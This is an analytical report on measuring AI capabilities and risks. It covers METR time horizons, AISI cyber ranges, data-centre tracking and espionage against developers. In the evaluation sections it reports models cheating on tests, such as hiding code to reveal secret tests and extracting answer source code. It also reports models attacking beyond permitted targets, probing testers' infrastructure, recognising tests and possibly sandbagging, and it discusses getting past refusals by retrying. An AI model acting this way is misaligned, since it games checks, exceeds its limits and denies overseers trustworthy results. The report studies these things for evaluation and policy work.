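To judge a threat from a test score, the tester has to make assumptions about the attacker, the target and the defences. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success in AISI's tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, partly because they struggled to obtain and keep the computing power they would need.

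A low score is often better evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous, provided that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If a model can't reliably do a well-defined task that takes a person a day, it presumably can't run a research project that takes months. METR estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, could do software tasks that take a person between 75 and 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

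### METR's time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts by paying skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write the curve as

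*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the point where (*t*/*h*)^*b* equals a quarter. For a model with *h* = 8 hours and *b* = 1, that point is 2 hours, so two newspapers could truthfully call the same model an eight-hour model and a two-hour model.

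The horizon measures how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes much faster than a person would. A model's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR, for example, put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone worried about a particular attack can't use the horizon to determine which of these groups it belongs to.

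The human times also depend on how familiar people are with the work. METR's professionals came to each task without background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who has maintained the same system for ten years might need far less time.

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI calculated from METR's later results that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Models then began to exceed what the tasks could measure, and from May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new assessment, which used longer and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models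 such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they are best taken as approximate.

The models did worse on the parts of the new assessment that tested judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's staff scored, and that the staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

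Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply. He says the length of task that models handled inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

Naam is probably right about office work, where it can take weeks to learn whether a decision was good. His objection applies less to hacking, because an attacker finds out at once whether a password works or a program crashes. In that respect, hacking resembles METR's tidy tasks more than most jobs do. A security organisation should therefore discount a long time horizon heavily when judging whether a model could plan a military campaign, but less when judging whether it could break into a server.

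### Three results for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, could do, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

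METR then had to decide what to do with these runs, and its estimate of the 50% horizon depended almost entirely on the decision.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Discarding the run left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

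METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but it does not rest on METR's own measurement.

GPT-5.6 Sol is one of several models that have cheated during testing. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models AISI tested cheated unprompted in between 7.8 per cent (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1 per cent (GPT-5.4) of runs. AISI treats these rates as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models afterwards helped little, because they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

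Cheating can make a test score unreliable but still show what a model can do. During a faulty task that had no solution, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. AISI said the attempt might have worked if its systems had been less secure. An analyst should discard the score for that task but record the incident, which is better evidence of the model's hacking ability than the task could have provided.

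### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI also measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that testers build for a model to attack. The best known, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, then carry out a series of intrusions. AISI counts the steps the model completes, so a partial attack earns some credit.

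In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

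Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, and with 6 it runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the two scores alone don't prove the newer version was better, though its success on Cooling Tower suggests it was. The change from no completed attacks to several is much stronger evidence of improvement.

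The Last Ones is also an easy target in some ways, because it has no defenders and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI responded with a harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to build. It has stronger security controls, automated protection on its machines and no planted attack route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs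 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Small samples are no longer much of a concern here, but the test setup is. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody was monitoring the network, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

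Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the newest models, working without human help, might well be able to break into some British companies' networks, given the security habits his agency commonly sees.

Irregular, a private firm that tests models for hacking ability, reached a more reserved verdict. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". On Irregular's evasion tasks, the model scored 52 per cent, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If evasion here means escaping detection, these tasks measure a skill that an unwatched network like Zero Energy does not test.

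OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the highest level of its risk scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Much of the apparent difference between the assessments by OpenAI, AISI and Irregular comes from the word "hardened", which can describe a well-configured network with no staff or one with trained defenders on duty overnight. The three may therefore agree about what Astra did. Anyone relying on such an assessment should ask which kind of network the testers meant.

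### Public access, privileged access and observed misuse

Suppose three analysts want to know whether a new model can break into hospital networks. One has an ordinary account, another has the developer's permission to test the model before release, and the third works for the developer and reads its logs.

An analyst with an account learns what any customer could get from the model, and other people can repeat the tests. But if the model refuses to help, the analyst can't easily tell whether it has the ability. Public weights remove much of this difficulty. When AISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, it met occasional refusals and got past them by trying again a few times.

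Privileged access gives a better estimate of the worst case. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, as well as the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, which outside testing would not have revealed. In return, OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

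The developer's analyst has logs of attacks on real targets. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers faced organisations with staff, odd old machines and some chance of noticing the intrusion, and they mostly failed. Such logs are more direct evidence of whether a model can do real damage than any simulation. But they cover only the attackers whom the developer has noticed, and they do not separate the model's ability from the skill of the person using it. They also become available only after somebody has been attacked. If an intruder runs an open model on rented computers, the developer has no logs of the attack.

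For the hospital question, privileged testing is probably the best source before release, and observed misuse is probably the best afterwards. Public access is the weakest of the three on the day of release, but it is the only one most non-state organisations can rely on. It also lets them check whether the other two analysts are telling the truth.

### Models that outsiders can't test

In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematics produced by an unreleased model. Mathematicians could check the proofs without using the model, so the publication was unusually good evidence that OpenAI had abilities in-house that the public lacked. A correct proof shows that the model could do at least this much in mathematics, a subject OpenAI chose. It doesn't show how many failed attempts OpenAI left out, how much computing power each proof took, or whether the model is good at hacking.

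A company's internal model may be a few weeks ahead of its public one, or may never be released. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased, and it launched the model on 3 September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon the rollout of the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. An outsider who ranked companies by their public models that autumn would have missed GPT-6.1 Astra.

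The gap can also exist between versions of a single model. AISI's May results for Mythos Preview came from a later version with the same name, and AISI notes that such versions can change its estimates without a new release. Even when the model is the same, the public usually gets it with safeguards that an internal user may not have. This matters to an organisation worried about insiders or thieves, who might obtain the model without those safeguards.

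More rigorous testing of public models can't close this gap. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that much of the best information about the automation of AI research stays inside companies. It recommends that developers voluntarily publish more of this information and that Congress require them to disclose how they manage the risks. Until then, outside observers should assume that a developer's internal models are at least as capable as its best public model.

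### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, and tests often look artificial, with an oddly tidy network or a goal that no real customer would set. AISI found that an AI agent in a sealed test environment identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite countermeasures. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

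Tests of conduct suffer most when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may follow the rules during the test and break them elsewhere. Estimates of ability suffer only if the model deliberately performs worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers take this possibility seriously, and AISI has tried ten methods of detecting it, but a poor score usually has a more ordinary cause, such as a token limit or a broken tool.

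Two results for GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to tell whether a model will stay within its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Weeks later AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra's score of zero in OpenAI's test therefore doesn't mean that it stays within its limits. Astra may have recognised the test, OpenAI may have trained away the particular fault it was testing for, or the two tests may measure different things.

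METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could catch such behaviour and was willing to report it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a clean result from outside testing can't by itself show whether a model behaves well or has learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR says that checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

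### How much warning a defender gets

A defender such as a hospital often needs a deadline for finishing its repairs more than it needs an exact score. A closed model's acquiring a dangerous ability matters less for that deadline than the date when anyone can download a model with the same ability. Until then, safeguards and account bans partly protect the hospital. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

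AISI measures this lag by finding the older closed model that a new open one matches. In July 2026 it compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, with earlier models. On short hacking tasks GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

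Mythos Preview, a closed model, showed a new ability in April 2026 when it completed The Last Ones. Adding the lag of 4 to 7 months gives a window from August to November 2026. November looks like the better guess, because The Last Ones is a long attack and the longer lag came from long attacks. A careful defender would still plan for August, because finishing early does much less harm than finishing late.

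This estimate assumes that open models will keep catching up at the same rate. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict whether they will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, so November could be too early. The measured gap also depends on the test. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4-Pro about 8 months behind the frontier in general ability, while AISI placed it 5 months behind on short hacking tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

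The window could also start too late, because it is counted from the date when outsiders learned of the ability, and the developer, and perhaps its rivals, may have had it for some time before then. It also depends on nobody stealing the closed model and on the model's safeguards holding, yet AISI said in its first trends report, in December 2025, that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Price adds little protection, since AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, about half as much as with Claude Opus 4.6.

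The scanner manufacturer that needs twelve weeks to supply an update will finish at the end of June if it starts on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is more than a month before the window opens. If it waits for an open model to appear in August, hospitals may be exposed until late October.

The NCSC made a similar calculation in December 2026. Haigh cited a lag of 4 to 6 months and expected open models with hacking abilities like Astra's during 2027. Counting from Astra's launch on 3 September gives January to March, but Haigh named only the year, which is about as precise as the evidence allows. He still told organisations to fix flaws within hours and to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

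## Finding AI projects through buildings, chips, money and people

While a developer is still building a data centre or training a model, outsiders have no finished model to test, so they have to estimate the project from its inputs, mainly buildings, electricity, chips, money and skilled people. These inputs can show that a company or government is preparing a large project and roughly how large it is, but they reveal very little about what the finished model will be able to do.

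### Signs of a project and when they appear

| Sign | What it shows | When it appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Land clearing, buildings, outdoor equipment | From the first earthworks, though clouds and the price of new images cause delays | Warehouses look similar, and the chips are invisible |
| Building and air-quality permits | Address, owner, planned buildings, generators | Usually before construction | Plans change, and some authorities publish nothing online |
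| Cooling equipment | Rough power of the computers inside | Often weeks or months before they run | Different types look alike from above |
| Power connections | How much grid electricity a site could take | During construction | A substation may serve a neighbour, and on-site turbines need no grid |
| Chip shipments | Who has bought how much computing power | About three months before use, though sales figures come out later | Buyers can rent out chips or move them |
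| Procurement notices | Suppliers, quantities, sometimes the customer | Before delivery | Buyers may install less than they announce |
| Hiring | Skills and places a developer needs | Sometimes months before the work | A vacancy may only replace someone who left |
| Publications | Methods and collaborators | After the work, if ever | Authors choose what to reveal |

Observers had twenty months' notice before the first building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, began working. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log kept by a non-profit research institute, puts the start of land clearing in October 2023 and the first working building in June 2025. Epoch AI's analysts used coloured smears in the satellite image, left by the building's turning fans, as part of the evidence that it was running. For later buildings they also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers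 and cars parked in front. One of the three zones never got enough cooling for AI chips, so anyone who judged the project by its cleared land would have overestimated it.

Developers who build quickly give observers less warning. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a Memphis site owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where the first chips were working less than eight months after land clearing. The company already had a building there, and it put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by a commercial tracker, lists grid power only for the older Colossus 1 site nearby, so an observer who watched only grid connections would have missed Colossus 2, the larger site.

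Company announcements are easy to read, but the dates in them can be wrong by more than a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images of the site. On 21 April 2025 the builder, Khazna, reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study. But the company had also promised to have the site running by September 2025, and it later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

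Financial documents tend to come later than images but can be more exact. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX filed a document that listed 110,000 chips for the first stage of Colossus 2, an additional 110,000 for the second and at least 220,000 more for the third, figures that satellite images could not have provided. Government projects do not file such documents, but they still have to buy their chips from suppliers.

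People are harder to trace than buildings, chips or money. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found only two that included monitoring where researchers work. Outsiders can read job advertisements, but a developer can fill its most sensitive posts from existing staff without advertising them.

### From cooling fans to megawatts

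Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate a site's power from that equipment. The analysts first check that the building is a data centre by looking for three features together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. They then count the units, measure the fans and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. This gives the IT power, which is the power available to the computers themselves:

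IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies.

The analysts counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling-water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. The method failed at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed. The method does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

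Epoch AI estimates IT power from photographs and says that 80 per cent of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, it also used its reference data to adjust the model, so the error could be larger at unfamiliar sites.

The Federation of American Scientists also tried estimating power capacity from images of substations. At Colossus 1, its analyst saw a third substation about as big as one that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, and inferred that it could supply about the same. The utility's announcement matched this estimate. This is useful evidence for the method, although the analyst had earlier worked on Epoch AI's project, so the two efforts aren't fully independent.

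Images can also show whether a company keeps to its permits. The same study reports that xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1. In April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October showed 12.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whom the study cites, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal too little about the number and type of chips, or the power they use, to track the spread of computing power. The Federation's analyst accepts that images can't show chips, and adds that they are poorly suited to finding data centres without a lead. The first clue usually comes from something said or written. For example, Epoch AI found a group of Amazon buildings in Mississippi after the New York Times had reported on them. Knowing the county,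 its analysts searched images for cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

### How much the trackers cover

In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 the estimate had risen to 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79. The interval is wide partly because the world total is uncertain. Epoch AI bases that total on its chip sales figures, which come from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

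The missing half probably differs from the half that Epoch AI has found. Most of the sites it has found are in the United States, and it warns that it may miss many data centres below 100 MW. A database like this is good for comparing the largest data centres, but a project missing from it may still exist.

Finding out who owns chips is easier than finding out where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them, but had located the buildings for only 15 per cent. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners, so some could be at hidden sites.

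SemiAnalysis, the private research firm that had written about DeepSeek before its breakthrough, covers far more buildings. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 6,000, using property records, permits, utility filings, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images analysed with the help of software. The firm then compares the power at each operator's sites with the power needed for the chip deliveries it estimates for that operator. If a company has bought more chips than its known buildings can run, either it will be short of power or the list is missing a building.

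SemiAnalysis sells this data to cloud companies, chip suppliers and investors as a spreadsheet with quarterly updates. The firm says the data shows which buildings OpenAI and Anthropic use, and how much of each serves training, but it publishes no error margins. In an article disputing reports that developers had cancelled half of the data centres planned for 2026, SemiAnalysis pointed out that its forecast for large cloud companies' own North American sites had moved by only about 1 per cent in six months, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. The firm's cloud customers are better evidence of accuracy, because they know their own buildings and would notice bad errors, but outsiders can't see what those customers think of the data.

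China is harder to cover, because local authorities publish less and the trackers know the buildings less well. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) therefore started from written sources. Strider searched for centres that had a Chinese owner, had been publicly announced before March 2025, and were described by Chinese sources as "intelligence computing" centres, as supercomputing centres or as used for machine learning. Of the 207 it found, 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced.

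The report's headline figure is 750 exaflops of computing capacity, far above the government's target of 105 for AI in 2025. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second.) But the figure counts the full planned size of every project, including those that may take another ten years to complete. It also adds together speeds measured in different number formats, and the same chip may be about twice as fast in one format as in another. The report bases its total on 184 centres in one passage and 170 in another, while its breakdown adds up to 168. Strider and SCSP disclose the first two problems, and anyone who quotes the figure should mention them too.

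The list of owners and suppliers is probably more useful. Strider identified 318 organisations directly involved in the centres and added their parent companies to make 856. Using procurement records, it found that 88 had ties to the Chinese armed forces, the defence industry or entities under US restrictions. It also found that 25 of the 318 had published AI research with institutes affiliated with the armed forces since 2017. These ties vary in strength. A registered army supplier may sell the army something unrelated to AI, and a joint paper doesn't show that a data centre does military work. The method also finds only announced centres, so it would miss a secret military site.

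### Who is using the building

Even a perfect description of a data centre may not show who uses its computing capacity, which is what a security organisation most wants to know. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that Anthropic, a competitor, agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity. The agreement need not have changed anything visible from above, so an analyst relying on overhead images could have kept attributing that capacity to SpaceXAI, overestimating its resources and underestimating Anthropic's.

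That deal was public, but many are secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site at 237 MW of IT power but marks its presumed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Users are even harder to identify in rival countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its chips unless suppliers are required to identify their customers.

### From power to training compute

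Analysts can still try to estimate how large a training run a site could support. Colossus 2 is a good example because they can check part of the result against SpaceX's filing. Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 946 MW in June 2026.

1. Assume that each AI chip, or accelerator, needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. Then 946,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW gives about 630,000 accelerators.
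2. Each can do about 5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. This speed is Epoch AI's total for the site, 2.2 × 10^21, divided by the 440,000 chips in SpaceX's filing.
3. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds.
4. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Assume that they average 40 per cent of their top speed.

Multiplying these gives

630,000 × (5 × 10^15) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^28 operations,

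which is more than a hundred times the threshold in California's SB 53.

The filing shows that the first step overestimated the chip count by 43 per cent. The site has 440,000 chips and about 2.15 kW of IT power for each, not the assumed 1.5 kW. The corrected total is 7.6 × 10^27 operations. The 40 per cent is also an assumption. Epoch AI reports that data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, but a chip can draw power while doing little useful work, so this range can't confirm or rule out the 40 per cent.

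The errors multiply from one step to the next. The table uses Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for the power, 1.5 to 2.15 kW per chip, and 30 to 50 per cent of top speed. The last row assumes that a single run may use between a quarter and all of the site, because three companies share Colossus 2.

| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 676 MW | 1,324 MW | 2.0 |
| Accelerators | 314,000 | 883,000 | 2.8 |
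| Operations in 100 days, whole site | 4.1 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 4.7 |
| Operations in 100 days, one run | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 19 |

The errors will usually partly cancel, so the extremes are unlikely. Even the lowest figure is ten times California's threshold, so an outsider can say with some confidence that the site could train a frontier model. But if two companies had similar sites, it wouldn't be possible to tell from outside which had trained the larger model.

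Figures for a site's power also go out of date quickly. By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, so the June estimate was already about a quarter too low.

Assuming that Chinese sites use American chips would cause another error. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By its figures, Colossus 2 had about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt in June and Horinger had about 480 in August, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same electricity. An analyst who knew only Horinger's electrical power and assumed it used Nvidia chips would have overestimated its computing power by a factor of about 2.5.

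### What an alarm proves

Finding a hidden project is harder than measuring a known one, because most of the places that look suspicious are innocent. Imagine that an organisation has a list of 1,000 suspect sites, of which 50, or 5 per cent, really hide a project. It has an indicator, perhaps an unusual amount of heat in infrared images, that fires at 80 per cent of the true sites and 10 per cent of the innocent ones. (These rates are only for illustration.)

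The indicator fires at 40 true sites and 95 innocent ones. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

False alarms outnumber true ones because far more sites have no AI project than have one. Many people would guess that an alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being true, because they confuse the chance that an alarm is true with the chance that a project sets one off.

A second indicator of the same quality helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Records of chip sales might qualify, since an innocent factory that gives off heat has no special reason to buy AI chips. The second indicator would flag 32 true sites and 9 or 10 innocent ones among the 135 that set off the first, which raises the chance that a flagged site is a true one to about 77 per cent.

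Suppose the organisation counts cooling fans instead. An ordinary data centre that runs hot will also have many fans, so a site that wrongly triggers the first indicator will probably trigger the second. If the fan count confirms 95 per cent of the true alarms and 80 per cent of the false ones, 38 true sites and 76 innocent ones remain, and the chance that a flagged site is a true one rises only to 33 per cent. A second analyst's agreement likewise adds little evidence if both analysts rely on the same press release or image.

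Requiring more evidence also means missing more projects. An organisation that relies on the first indicator alone misses 10 of the 50 true sites, while one that waits for both independent indicators misses 18. Whether the extra misses are acceptable depends on how much the organisation would lose by acting on a false alarm.

The share of suspect sites that hide a project matters as much as the quality of the indicators. If only one in 1,000 does, a site that sets off the same alarm has a less than 1 per cent chance of hiding one. Developers who learn what the watchers look for will also try to avoid it, so an indicator that worked in the past may stop working.

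### Smaller and scattered projects

Input tracking works because frontier models need enormous amounts of hardware. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, it can use a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the necessary computing power falls. They consider satellites reliable for sites above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and doubtful below that. As monitors have to look for smaller sites, the buildings become harder to tell apart and the number of candidates grows. The indicator in the detection example therefore becomes less accurate, and a smaller share of the candidates are real AI sites.

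Better chips have a similar effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and that computing power per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need less than 10 MW after about five and a half years. Assuming algorithms also halved the necessary operations every year, this drop would take a little over two years.

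Distributed training, which splits one run between many sites, could also make AI projects harder to find by satellite. In the Google DeepMind method that Clark describes, the sites exchange only part of the model at a time, keep training while they do so, and send the updates as low-precision numbers. Twenty sites of 6.5 MW each could hold those 100,000 H100s, and each site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

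Yet a developer that splits the project up still has to buy all 100,000 chips, and it now has twenty landlords, twenty power connections and more staff who might talk. Splitting the project therefore makes it much harder to detect with satellite images, but has less effect on detection through sales records.

The usual reply is that the largest projects will remain easy to spot even if small ones become hard to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to comparable industrial plants. It adds that secret government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

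A determined state could hide some of this evidence. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so a large site might not need a visible power line. Strider and SCSP describe a small Chinese data centre 30 metres under the sea that uses the water for cooling. That data centre is publicly known, and nobody has shown that the approach would work for a secret project a hundred times larger.

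The reply is right for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so their projects have become easier to find. The reply is much weaker for developers who are behind them. Colossus 1 held the world record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and by November 2026 that was less than 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A group that is content with the AI abilities of two years ago can use a site that few analysts would bother to examine.

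An organisation worried about such followers would do better to watch chip sales and talk to people. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using customs data and whistleblowers, including contractors and local residents who notice something odd. Small projects have fewer potential whistleblowers, so whistleblowers are also most useful against the projects that are easiest to find by other means.

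## Espionage against AI developers and surveillance of their staff

Satellite images and chip sales can show how large an AI project is, but they seldom show who will use the computing capacity or how good the model will be. An employee of the developer could often answer both questions. Spies therefore have reason to approach the company and its staff, even if they never gain access to the model.

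### Weights, methods, plans and people

A foreign intelligence service or a rival company may want to copy a model, assess it, or influence the people who build it. A target's value depends on which of these is the aim.

| Target | To copy | To assess | To influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Most valuable: anyone with enough chips can run the model at once | Most valuable: unlimited tests that the developer can't see | Little value, unless the spy can alter them |
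| Training methods | Valuable but slow to use | Useful for predicting the next model | Little value |
| Plans | Little value | Useful for release dates, customers and chip purchases | Valuable: a government or rival can act before the company does |
| People | Valuable: engineers know things that no document records | Useful: they can explain what the test scores leave out | Most valuable: a spy can flatter, bribe or threaten them |

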